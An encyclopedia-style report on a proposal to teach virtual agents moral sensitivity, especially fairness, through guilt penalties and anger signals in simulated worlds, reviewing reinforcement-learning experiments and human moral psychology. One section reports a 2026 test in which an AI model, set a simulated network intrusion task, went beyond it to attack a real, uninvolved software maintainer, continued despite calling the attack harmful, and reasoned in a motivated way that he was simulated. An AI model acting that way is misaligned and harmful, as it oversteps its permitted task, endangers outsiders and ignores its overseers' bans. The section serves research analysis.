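# Teaching virtual agents moral sensitivity through emotion-eliciting situations

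## The proposal and how agents learn from reward

Teaching virtual agents moral sensitivity through emotion-eliciting situations is a proposal for giving computer programs moral values, especially fairness. A virtual agent is a program that controls a character in a simulated world. Designers would put these agents in a world with others, let them learn from experience, and arrange some encounters so that unfair treatment triggers an emotion, or an internal signal that functions as one. Over many encounters, the agents should acquire moral sensitivity, the ability to notice a morally relevant feature of a situation before judging it or acting on it. The proposal belongs to machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically, and is modeled on how children grow up among other people. Several research groups have built parts of it, but no one has built the whole.

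For example, two agents, A and B, might be gathering berries in a virtual field where ten have ripened. A gets there first, picks eight and leaves two. Under the proposal, this triggers anger in B and guilt in A, which would not happen in an ordinary simulation. A can see B's anger, which may change how B behaves towards A afterwards. A's guilt is internal and acts as a penalty. The hope is that A will learn to divide the berries evenly, and later to divide other things fairly with agents it has never met. The proposal does not depend on whether A feels anything, because it needs only a functional emotion, an internal state that plays the role of an emotion in learning and choice.

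### Early plans to raise agents in virtual worlds

In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (2007), Bugaj and Goertzel discussed how to teach ethics to early forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines with roughly the range of a human mind. They doubted that a list of principles would be enough. Even a simple rule against harming humans needs amending once one group of humans attacks another, and the amended rule soon needs amending again. The learner has to pick up the skill of applying principles in context. People pass that skill on through shared experience, and Bugaj and Goertzel thought machines would probably have to learn it the same way. One of their five imperatives, experiential groundedness, is that nobody should expect an agent to act on an ethical principle unless it has experienced or watched many examples of that principle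 in action. They also wanted the learner to face real situations that call for moral judgment, with teachers who reward or reproach it. The teachers had to behave well themselves, because a learner that imitates people will also imitate their hypocrisy.

*AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) then described a setting for this, a class of online virtual worlds loosely resembling human preschools. Early systems could be taught and tested there.

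Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that an agent that has not yet learned to share with its peers will get little from instruction about the abstract nature of justice, because it has no experience to relate it to. Once the agent understands everyday sharing, the abstract principle can help it with hard cases. They drew on Goertzel's earlier theory of stages, developed with Bugaj, which combined the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's account of reasoning about justice with Carol Gilligan's account of empathy in personal relationships. They planned to try this teaching in OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, with human players as teachers in a shared game world. The agent could also watch how others fared when they behaved well or badly.

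Goertzel and Pitt would initially bias the agent's goals towards winning its teacher's approval. That gives the agent a reason to share berries while the teacher is watching, but it is much less clear what the agent will do once the teacher has gone.

A later proposal, written for a contest to design a dataset of ethical examples, also relied on Kohlberg's stages but argued against using any fixed dataset. The author argued that a learner of norms needs situations it can take part in and people who fit their corrections to its level, as adults do when they give a small child flat prohibitions and leave the exceptions for later. The author assumed that the learner already has a drive to find out what the norms are and did not explain how to build one. Critics of the comparison with children tend to focus on this gap.

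These were plans, and they described the learning rule only vaguely. Researchers have since run more modest and more precise simulations, usually using reinforcement learning.

### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with, including other agents, is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (which bushes have berries, where B is standing), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. No one tells it which action was correct. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to increase the total reward it collects over time.

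Suppose each berry that A picks earns a reward of 1. Walking across the field to a full bush earns nothing on the way, yet it is plainly a good thing to do. To handle this, many methods have the agent learn a value function, an estimate of how much future reward a situation leads to. The value of a situation is the expected sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The designer or the environment fixes the reward. The value is the agent's own forecast, built up from experience, and it can be wrong. (One theory of human values treats them as a forecast of this kind, encoded in feelings.)

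When B's anger has consequences, the action with the higher immediate reward can have the lower value. Suppose A can take eight of ten berries or split them evenly, and that taking eight angers B, who gets up early the next day and strips the field. Taking eight earns A 8 today and 0 tomorrow, while splitting earns 5 on each day. With γ at 0.9, the two-day value of taking eight is 8 and the value of splitting is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, so A learns to split. This involves no guilt or anything one would want to call fairness. A has learned that B retaliates, and it would go back to taking eight from a partner too weak to do so.

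### Guilt as a negative reward

Guilt enters as an amount subtracted from A's reward when A's action leaves B short. A simple version is

reward = berries A gets − w × (5 − berries B gets)

where the penalty applies only if B gets fewer than five. The weight w is the strength of the guilt. Taking eight leaves B three berries short and so earns 8 − 3w, while splitting still earns 5.

If one morning is repeated many times, with no retaliation from B and w set to 2, guilt changes what A learns. A starts with an estimate of 0 for each action. After every trial, it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Taking eight now earns 2, so that estimate rises to 0.2, then 0.38, and levels off at 2. The estimate for splitting levels off at 5. As long as A sometimes acts at random, it tries both actions and eventually learns to split. Without guilt,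 the estimate for taking eight would have levelled off at 8, and A would have kept taking. Once trained, A seldom incurs the penalty, because its low estimate for taking eight leads it to split, roughly as a person may avoid an act they expect to feel bad about. Guilt has this effect only if w is large enough. At 0.5, taking eight earns 6.5, which is still more than the 5 from splitting, so guilt does not change what A does.

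Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tested a similar setup with lotteries instead of berries. Two agents took turns choosing for both of them between a sure payment and a 50/50 gamble. If the decider gambled and the partner ended up with less than the gamble's average payout, the decider's reward fell by the shortfall times a weight, w. The agents chose the sure payment 10% of the time with no penalty, 15% with a weight of 0.5, 40% with a weight of 1, and 46% with a weight of 1.118. People playing a similar game chose it 48% of the time when a partner's money was also at stake.

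The weight of 1.118 came from the happiness ratings of those 40 people. Mehta and Shah present the close match as evidence that human data can set the strength of artificial guilt, but that is hard to accept on these numbers. The standard error of the weight was 7.39, so the ratings are quite compatible with no guilt effect, and each condition had only one training run. The match is also only between overall rates, so agents could choose the sure payment as often as people do but in quite different rounds. The finding that a large enough penalty changes the policy, while a small one barely does, is easier to believe and is expected from the berry arithmetic.

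In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) put four simulated agents on a grid with twelve berries. The agents lose health at every step, regain some by eating, and can throw berries to one another. In one version, tall agents can see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. An agent's reward goes up by 0.4 when it improves the condition of whoever is worst off, and down by 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. Woodgate and colleagues liken the bonus to happiness at helping and the penalty to guilt. Societies of these agents were fairer than societies without the extra signal. Their overall welfare was higher, and their worst-off member was better off.

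Neither experiment includes B's anger, but *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) models a similar reaction in a simulation of 400 agents, some of which queue outside a grocery store. When an agent jumps the queue, the witnesses direct a negative emotion at it, something like anger or disdain, which triggers shame or guilt in the offender. Agents that took such emotions into account kept to the queue more often, and their society did better. But Tzeng and colleagues supplied the queueing norm themselves and assumed that every agent shows its emotions honestly and reads those of others correctly. Their agents also choose actions by weighing beliefs, desires and likely outcomes, rather than through the reward learning described above.

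The trigger for guilt differs between experiments. In the lottery it is a partner's poor payout, in the harvest a missed chance to help the worst off, and in the queue a broken rule. Each trigger reflects its designer's view of what agents owe one another, and the agent has no other view to learn from. The same is true of the berry penalty. It would push A towards five berries each even if B had already eaten or A had planted the bushes, when that division may not be fair.

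Changing the reward is a common approach in machine ethics. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) started from 605 search results and found that most of the relevant studies alter either the reward or the policy. The only widely used test environments involved sharing resources, often in foraging games. The survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) reports that emotional variables also often serve as reward for learning agents. Using emotions as reward is harder outside a toy environment, and another survey, *Artificial Emotion* (2025), describes two obstacles. Social emotions have no measure comparable to a game's score or a robot's battery level, and in a complex social exchange it is difficult to tell which action led to which emotional outcome. The berry field avoids both problems only because its designer counts the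 berries and lets a single act cause a single emotion.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the proposal needs five claims.

1. People become sensitive to fairness partly through emotional experience. A child who gets the small share, or who faces the anger of the one who got it, would have to learn something that a stated rule does not teach.
2. Designers can give an agent the part of emotion that does this work. If guilt teaches by making an act costly, subtracting a number may be enough. If it teaches by drawing attention to the other person's loss, or only because it hurts, the number may leave out what counts.
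3. A virtual world can supply the needed situations. Ten berries and one partner will not do. The world would need goods, partners and grievances so varied that unfairness is the main thing the upsetting events have in common.
4. What the agent then learns is fairness and not a proxy, meaning a feature that goes with fairness in training but can come apart from it elsewhere. "Leave five berries" is a proxy, and so is "do whatever keeps B from looking angry". Either one produces faultless conduct in the field as described. The first goes wrong when twenty berries ripen and the second when B is away.
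5. The result carries over to real people, who disagree about what is fair, sometimes hide their anger or fake it, and want a great many things besides berries.

These claims can fail separately. If children turned out to learn fairness without much help from emotion, a guilt penalty would still change what an agent does, and the proposal would lose only its reason for preferring emotional events to some other penalty. A failure of premise 4 would be worse and harder to notice. Mehta and Shah, for instance, evaluated their agents on fresh rounds of the same lottery that had trained them. In such a test, an agent that has learned to care about its partner's losses can get the same score as one that has learned a good proxy for caring.

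## Moral sensitivity, and whether it requires emotion

If A leaves B short of berries, A may have failed to notice that B would go hungry, or it may have noticed and taken the berries anyway. In the early 1980s, the psychologist James Rest distinguished these kinds of failure in a model of what has to go right for someone to act morally. Educators have used the model for decades to design ethics teaching, and it also helps show which part of morality an emotional upbringing might teach.

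### Rest's four components

In Rest's model, moral sensitivity is awareness of how one's actions affect other people and of the options one has. Moral judgment is working out which of those options is right. Moral motivation is putting the right option ahead of other things one wants, and moral character is the persistence and self-control to carry it out. In *Assessing Ethical Skills*, Narvaez (2009) treats the four components as skills and calls them sensitivity, judgment, focus and action.

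Suppose A wants B to eat well but strips the low bushes because they are nearest, leaving only high ones that B is too short to reach. A cares about B but has not noticed B's height, which is a failure of sensitivity. Stronger guilt would not help a person in A's position, because guilt usually starts when someone realizes what they have done. In the simulation, however, the program counts B's berries itself and lowers A's reward whether or not A has observed anything about B. If A can observe B's height, this penalty may eventually teach A to look at it, because height helps predict the reward.

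A person can notice what matters morally in a situation and still fail in other ways. A con artist notices sooner than most people who is lonely and who has just lost a husband, but he lacks moral motivation and exploits them. A clerk may see a colleague being cheated, know it is wrong and badly want to speak up, but stay silent in the meeting because of a weakness of character. Judgment can also fail, as when a parent notices that one child did most of the picking and that the other is hungrier, but weighs the two claims badly.

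Records of dental students suggest that moral sensitivity, judgment, motivation and performance on practical cases are separate abilities. Across five cohorts totaling 385 students, correlations between measures of these abilities ranged from −0.08 to 0.34, so a student's score on one was a poor guide to the others. A training method could therefore improve one without improving the rest.

### Sensitivity as a kind of perception

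A con artist may notice a widow's loneliness without seeing it as a reason to leave her alone. In Rest's model, this is a failure of motivation, but some philosophers influenced by Aristotle would say that he has not fully perceived her situation. John McDowell described virtue as "a sort of perceptual capacity" for recognizing what a situation requires of us. On this view, someone could hardly perceive the whole situation and not care.

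Moral sensitivity has a thin and a thick sense. In the thin sense, someone is sensitive if they pick out the features that people count as morally relevant. In the thick sense, those features also matter to them. The con artist is very sensitive, but only in the thin sense. Rest's separation of sensitivity from motivation fits the thin sense, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on unless otherwise noted.

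*Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) applies this philosophical tradition to machines. It takes three claims from McDowell, Martha Nussbaum, David Wiggins and Stuart Hampshire: no finite set of rules captures moral sensitivity, it is a practical skill, and it resembles perception. Nussbaum compares it to playing jazz, and Hampshire compares it to recognizing someone we know, which we do without working out who it is. The argument against rules is based largely on personal relationships. A rule has to refer to features that can recur, but what I owe a friend may depend on a history we share with nobody else.

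Graff gives the example of a healthcare robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. Its designers might give it a rule to alert the family whenever a refusal raises the risk of death. But whether it should alert them depends on how clearly the patient is thinking and whether his family is caring or overbearing. A better rule might mention "appropriate concern", but then the robot needs further rules for recognizing it, since people show it through tone of voice, visits and countless other things.

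Learning from examples avoids the need to write rules, but Graff thinks it runs into a problem raised by Ludwig Wittgenstein, that any finite set of examples can be continued in endlessly many ways. People mostly continue them in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing, including the ability to see a situation from someone else's side. When an adult corrects a child, the child also hears the tone of voice and the question "How would you feel?" A neural network trained on moral examples typically gets only a label that marks the act as wrong. Graff imagines a robot that has learned to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread. When shops start selling gluten-free bread, the robot stops him from buying that too, because it has learned to respond to how bread looks rather than to the harm.

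Graff doubts that more examples would fix this as they have for image recognition, because moral situations are much harder to turn into training data and society keeps producing situations no one trained for. Shared memories, Graff notes, can matter as much as anything in view. Graff still allows for machines in narrow areas where people want impersonal decisions, such as allocating scarce treatment after a disaster. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the danger of impersonal decisions. The tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had little freedom to look at each case.

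An emotional upbringing in a virtual world would give agents some of the background that labels leave out, but in its simplest form it does not answer Graff. The guilt penalty in the berry field is still a fixed rule, and moving it from the agent's program into its reward does not make it more sensitive to context. The agent must also generalize from a finite number of penalties, so it faces the problem of the gluten-free bread. A richer world could help if other agents' distress tracked what had actually gone wrong for them, but someone would still have to build those agents to become upset at the right things.

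Part of Graff's argument is already out of date. Graff wrote that nobody can ask a neural network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view, or get a sign that it has understood a correction. Anyone can now ask a language model to do this, and it will usually reply with sensible reasons. Graff counts good reasons as evidence of moral competence in people, but the 2026 experiments described below suggest that they can be poor evidence of it in a machine.

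### Emotion in human moral development

Premise 1 of the proposal is that people become sensitive to fairness partly through emotional experience. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, make the stronger claim that moral decisions require empathy. They write, "All machines by default are psychopaths." They distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what another person feels) from emotional empathy (sharing the feeling). They argue that a moral machine needs at least cognitive empathy, but it may not need emotions of its own for that.

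Much of their case draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt proposed social intuitionism, the theory that moral judgments usually come from fast, emotionally charged intuitions. Reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to justify the judgment or to influence other people. In one of Haidt's best-known stories, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many people condemn them, give reasons that the story rules out, and still condemn them after running out of reasons.

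Wheatley and Haidt (2005) tried to produce the intuition directly in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*. They hypnotized volunteers to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The volunteers then judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained their word. But in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled 50 studies of disgust unrelated to the act being judged and found an average effect of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The story of the siblings is also open to dispute, because many readers do not believe the act was harmless, so the reasons they gave were not empty.

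Even if Haidt is right, these experiments provide little evidence about premise 1. Their subjects were adults judging stories whose writers had already picked out the relevant facts, so the experiments do not test whether emotion taught those adults to notice such facts.

Psychopathy is a closer test of whether moral sensitivity requires emotion, because people with high psychopathic traits have shown little guilt or sympathy since they were young. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), Blair asked ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders about moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, think that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would not. The psychopathic group unexpectedly treated both as wrong whatever the teacher allowed, which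 may have been an attempt to look reformed. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did.

*Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) used a forced-choice version of the moral/conventional task, so participants gained nothing by calling every act seriously wrong. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well a person separated moral from conventional wrongs. The study was much larger than Blair's and better designed. It suggests that people with very little guilt can still learn which acts other people consider morally wrong. Their trouble is mostly that this knowledge affects them so little.

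The strongest evidence for premise 1 comes from patients whose prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, was damaged very early in life. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) described two of them in *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex*. One had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had had a tumor removed at three months. As adults, both had normal basic cognitive abilities, but they lied and stole and showed little remorse. Their reasoning about moral dilemmas resembled that of much younger people and focused mainly on avoiding punishment. Patients who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain the moral and social rules, which these two seem never to have properly learned.

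*Arrested Development* (Taber-Thomas et al., 2014) reports a similar contrast in a larger group, using simple hypothetical choices. Patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in childhood or adolescence were more likely than comparison participants to approve of breaking a moral rule, or hurting someone, for their own benefit. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected self-serving rule-breaking about as often as healthy people did. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to matter more for acquiring moral concern than for keeping it.

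That fits the idea that people learn from emotion, but it also fits a more mundane explanation. The patients in the 1999 study responded weakly to punishment in general and took little account of the future consequences of their decisions. A child with such damage may learn badly from every kind of penalty, including those that have nothing to do with guilt or anyone's anger. On that reading, the patients lost something closer to reinforcement learning than to moral emotion. Two patients are too few to decide between these explanations, and none of these studies measured how people learn to share.

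### Autism and the rationalist reply

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue against the view that morality depends on empathy. She pointed out that many autistic people find it hard to read what others think and feel, yet care a great deal about treating them properly. In some of the autobiographical accounts she discussed, autistic people describe explicitly working out how their behavior affects others, because it was not obvious to them at the time. Kennett argued that if empathy were the source of moral concern, these people should resemble psychopaths, but they do not. She concluded that morality is based on a concern to act on reasons, as Immanuel Kant thought.

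In *Morality in the Autistic Child*, Blair (1996) tested whether autistic children could distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The children could, even when they failed tests of understanding what other people believe. Difficulty understanding other people's beliefs therefore does not prevent a child from learning what counts as a moral wrong.

But Kennett's evidence does not fully support her conclusion, because recognizing an emotion is different from being affected by it. In a later study by Blair, autistic children showed bodily responses to pictures of people in distress, much as other children did. This suggests that autistic people, who retain moral concern, have trouble with cognitive empathy, whereas people with psychopathic traits, whose moral concern is impaired, have trouble with emotional empathy. We would expect this pattern if moral concern depended on being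 moved by distress, so there is little support for Kennett's view that reason alone is enough.

A virtual agent that classifies B's expression correctly has a form of cognitive empathy. Evidence from humans suggests that this is not enough to make the agent care about B, and that it is not always necessary for caring.

Language models are a more direct challenge to premise 1, because they learned to identify wrongs from text without living through quarrels of their own. A supporter of the premise can reply that the text came from people who did live through them, and that it is full of their guilt and anger. That is a fair account of the text's origins, but the supporter then concedes that a learner can acquire sensitivity in the thin sense secondhand. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler supposes an artificial agent that goes further, picking out morally relevant features and acting on them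 without any felt emotion. Current models have already shown considerable ability to pick out such features. Whether they act on them is a separate question, and experiments on artificial agents can separate the two abilities in ways that human studies cannot.

### Jiminy Cricket, an artificial conscience

An early experiment used one program to notice morally significant events and another to act. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a test from 25 text adventure games of the 1980s, in which a player types commands and reads what happens. Over six months, annotators went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marked morally significant events as good or bad, as affecting the player or others, and on a severity scale from 1 to 3. Even along efficient routes written by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned a reward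 were immoral.

The playing agent used one language model to suggest commands and reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each. Hendrycks and colleagues added a second language model, which had learned from labeled examples to recognize everyday wrongs. It read each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and scored how immoral it was. If the score passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the command's estimated value:

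adjusted value = estimated value − 10 × (1 if the judge flags the command, otherwise 0)

A value of ten was large enough to amount to a veto. The agent's average immorality score, the summed severity of its harmful acts towards others, fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90 per game. Its progress hardly changed, from 3.68% to 3.64% of the available points, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

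When the annotators' own labels replaced the second model as judge, immorality fell to 0.13. The playing agent and the veto were the same, so nearly all the harm that remained under the model's judgment came from wrongs it had missed. This was a failure of sensitivity. The model read only the command, so it could not tell whether "I take the lamp" was theft or tidying up, which depends on whose lamp it is. It was also weak by current standards, with 63.4% accuracy on a hard set of everyday moral questions.

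Hendrycks and colleagues also tried something closer to guilt than a veto. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward after an immoral command and left the agent to learn from it. With the perfect labels, this reduced immorality only to 1.26. The weak result may reflect the size of the penalty rather than a flaw in penalties generally, because 0.5 is far smaller than the veto of 10, and the berry example showed how much the weight matters. As they acknowledge, a penalty also has the advantage that it can depend on what an action turned out to do.

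The agent does not need to understand why an act is wrong in either version. With the veto, it does not even have to learn to avoid the act. Its value estimates come from the game's points, so it still assigns a high value to a robbery that scores well. Without the judge, nothing else in the agent would count against the robbery. Emotional training would have to change those estimates, and so change what the agent chooses when no judge is present.

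Later work still used games but improved how agents' actions were judged. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) used language models with social knowledge to restrict which actions an agent could consider. They reported 25% fewer harmful actions than earlier methods and slightly better play. In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, Pan and colleagues (2023) used 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories. They found a tension between earning points and behaving well, and reduced it by giving language-model agents moral instructions. By then the same model could choose an action and judge it, which would seem to solve the problem of judging actions without information about the whole situation.

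### Knowing better and acting anyway

A test in July 2026 showed that putting both abilities in one model does not guarantee that they work together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it try to get into a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond that task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

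Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise to the model's summary of its work so far, then either let the model continue or asked it about the target. With about four additions, the model usually described an attack as harmful and out of bounds when asked, but it went on attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

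Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where, if asked, they described the attack as harmful to real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between what the models said and did was clear in just three of them. The replays were also simulations, and models sometimes reason that they are in a simulation.

Someone who asks a model "Would this hurt a real person?" has already picked out the feature that matters. A correct answer shows good judgment, but moral sensitivity means noticing that feature unprompted, while doing something else. The models that attacked may therefore only superficially resemble the con artist, who has sensitivity but lacks motivation. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the model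 may never have considered harm, although its written reasoning need not record everything that influences it.

The explicit ban draws attention to the attack and also gives the model an order to obey, so either could explain the drop to 3 runs in 25. A more informative experiment would stop the model partway, have it write down who its next step would affect, and let it continue without forbidding anything. If the attacks stopped, the main problem would have been a lack of moral sensitivity.

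Motivation still looks like the larger part of Mythos 5's failure. The added information gave it the relevant facts, but it attacked as often as before. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it also gave more bad arguments than any other model, and every clearly invalid one favored the conclusion that he was simulated. Inattention alone would not produce errors that all favor the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from a drive to complete the task. Such a drive can also affect what a model notices, so failures of motivation and attention may not be fully separable.

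They suggest, though they could not test this, that the model's training in good conduct carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, that counts in favor of the proposal to teach agents through situations in which they have to act. It also counts against judging moral competence by stated reasons, as Graff would have us do with people.

An internal signal of guilt may be no more reliable. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in some tests of an early version of Mythos, the model's internal representation of guilt and shame became active, but the model went ahead anyway. A behaves similarly when its guilt weight is too small.

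## What an emotion is in a learning agent

In the berry field, guilt is a number that the designer subtracts from A's reward. Guilt in a person also involves judging that something went wrong and that they caused it. The thought keeps coming back, and other people can often see the guilt in their face. A designer could copy any of these parts without the others, so it matters which ones make the agent learn.

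### Appraisal

According to appraisal theory, an influential account in psychology, emotions come from how people evaluate events in light of their own concerns. The same rain can dismay a couple on their wedding day and delight a farmer whose crops need it. Someone who sees a loss as permanent feels sad, while someone who blames another person for the loss and feels able to do something about it is more likely to feel angry.

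Events that have nothing physical in common can also trigger the same emotion. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) quotes an example from the psychologists Ira Roseman and Craig Smith, in which the death of a parent and the birth of a child both cause sadness because someone appraises each as the loss of something they valued. Sotala suggests that a learner could therefore use emotions to decide which situations to treat as similar.

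Suppose three other agents cheat B. A agrees to pool its berries with B, then hides half of them. A trader sells B a water jar with a hidden crack. A neighbor promises B a meal for mending a fence, then denies it. These events share no object, place or movement, so an agent that learned only from how things look would have to learn about each one separately. But B can appraise all three the same way: I got less than we agreed, someone else caused this, and they did it on purpose. If that appraisal triggers anger, what B learns from the berries can carry over to the jar and the fence.

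Appraisal also distinguishes events that look alike. Agent A might put half its berries in the hollow tree to keep them dry, and tell B about it. Or frost might crack a jar, and B would lose just as much, but nobody would be to blame.

B needs some way to work out that there was an agreement and who broke it, and reinforcement learning offers little help. *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen, 2023) expresses three appraisals in terms of an agent's learning updates: whether an event is relevant to its goals, whether it helps or hinders them, and how much power the agent has over the situation. All three would be much the same for the trader's jar and the frozen one. Designers can add the missing appraisals by hand, but then they have supplied most of the idea of cheating before any emotional learning begins.

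### Reward, state and signal

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on learning agents with emotions. Most of the emotions in these papers serve as reward, change how the agent learns or chooses actions, or send a signal to others.

B's anger at the trader could play any of these roles. As a reward, it might be worth −3 points, and B would learn to avoid that trader. As a state, it would change what B does while it lasts, so that an angry B turns down an offer it would accept when calm. The social robot Maggie, for example, learned a separate set of action values for when it was afraid. Other designers let an emotion adjust the learning process, for instance by using surprise to adjust how far one experience shifts the agent's estimates. As a signal, B's anger might change how the trader behaves even if it changed nothing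 in B. Several of the surveyed agents had emotions that did not affect their own learning.

Showing guilt and learning from it are therefore separate abilities, and an agent can have either without the other. In the simplest version of the proposal, guilt must work as a reward for A, and B's anger must work as a signal to A.

Marinier and Laird (2008) tested emotion as a reward in *Emotion-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to find its way through a maze. It appraised its situation on dimensions such as suddenness, relevance to its goal and progress, and received the combined appraisal as its reward. It learned faster than a standard agent, which got feedback only when it reached the goal. But as Moerland and colleagues point out, the emotional agent's appraisals used an estimate of its distance from the goal, which the standard agent did not have. Some of the improvement may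 have come from this extra information.

Even a fair comparison would have supported only part of the proposal, because emotion helped this agent reach a goal its designers had already set, whereas guilt is supposed to change A's goal. The evidence in the wider literature is also limited. Most of the worlds in the survey were small, and Moerland and colleagues found no group that had reproduced another's emotional test scenario.

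### Emotions as prediction errors

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, ties emotion more closely to learning. Many reinforcement learning methods are driven by a prediction error, the difference between how things turned out and what the agent expected:

error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value the agent expected

If B expects five berries and finds two, with no later rewards to consider, the error is −3 and B lowers its estimate. Broekens proposes that all emotions are manifestations of such errors. Joy goes with a positive error and distress with a negative one. Fear is a negative error that the agent produces by imagining what might happen. Broekens describes his wife gripping their six-year-old son at the edge of a ravine, afraid because she pictures him falling. The boy doesn't imagine the fall, so he isn't afraid.

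In this theory, anger and guilt are parts of one exchange. When B looks angry, it tells A that B is now worse off and holds A responsible. If A gets the message, it lowers its estimate of the action that caused the trouble, and guilt is A's experience of that adjustment. A's guilty look then shows B that A got the message, so B has less reason to retaliate.

This guilt differs from the penalty in the berry field. With a guilt weight of 0.5, A loses 1.5 points every time it takes eight berries. In Broekens's theory, A would come to expect the resulting 6.5 points, the error would shrink to zero, and A would keep taking eight without any guilt. That is plausible for a hardened thief, but a teacher could not rely on this kind of guilt to keep working.

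Expectations cause a similar problem for B. Suppose B moves its estimate halfway towards each new result. On three mornings with two berries each, its errors are −3, −1.5 and −0.75, and within a week it hardly reacts. A is used to eight berries, so if it suddenly had to split them evenly, its error would be −3, the same as B's on the first morning. Prediction errors measure change from what an agent is used to, and agents can get used to unfair shares. To keep objecting to two berries, B needs some way to compare its share with A's.

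Broekens acknowledges that anger and guilt need more than standard reinforcement learning, because an agent has to attribute events to someone else's actions. He found counterparts in reinforcement learning for most appraisals, but not for those concerning agency and norms. B needs those appraisals to interpret its three losses as cheating.

### How a reward might become a value

Sotala tries to explain how people come to value things for their own sake. The theory is about humans and is meant to help AI systems learn what people want, but it also describes what would have to happen inside A for A to care about sharing.

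Sotala's account begins with evolution, which favors animals that leave more descendants. An animal cannot observe how its actions affect its lifetime fitness, so animals evolved to find things that usually helped, such as food and play, rewarding. The brain learns a value function from these rewards. To learn it efficiently, the brain has to group situations that promise similar rewards, and Sotala suggests that concepts develop for this purpose. A program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games did something similar. Its internal representation of Space Invaders placed some screens with similar values close together even though they looked different, and placed some similar-looking screens apart because their values differed.

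Sotala then proposes that the brain stores at least part of its value function as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. Affect behaves in some ways as a stored value should. It changes with an animal's needs, so rats that normally dislike an intensely salty taste come to like it when they are short of salt. It also spreads from an event to whatever leads up to it. Someone who fears snakes may start refusing trips to the zoo, then become anxious whenever a friend might suggest one. A learning agent similarly passes value back from one situation to the previous one.

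Finally, some concepts stay appealing after the reward that made them appealing has stopped. Sotala calls these intrinsic values, as opposed to instrumental values, which lose their appeal when the reward stops. For example, a child whose parents praise her for sharing may later share when nobody is there to praise her.

A standard learning agent does not take this last step. Suppose a teacher's approval adds 4 to A's reward for splitting the berries, so that A's estimate for splitting is 9 and its estimate for taking eight is 8. The teacher then leaves, and the reward for splitting drops to 5. If A moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the new reward each morning, the estimate falls to 8.6, then 8.24, then 7.92, and on the fourth morning A takes eight. If A's learning stopped when the teacher left, as it does for many AI models after training, A would keep sharing, but only because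 it could no longer learn that the reward had dropped.

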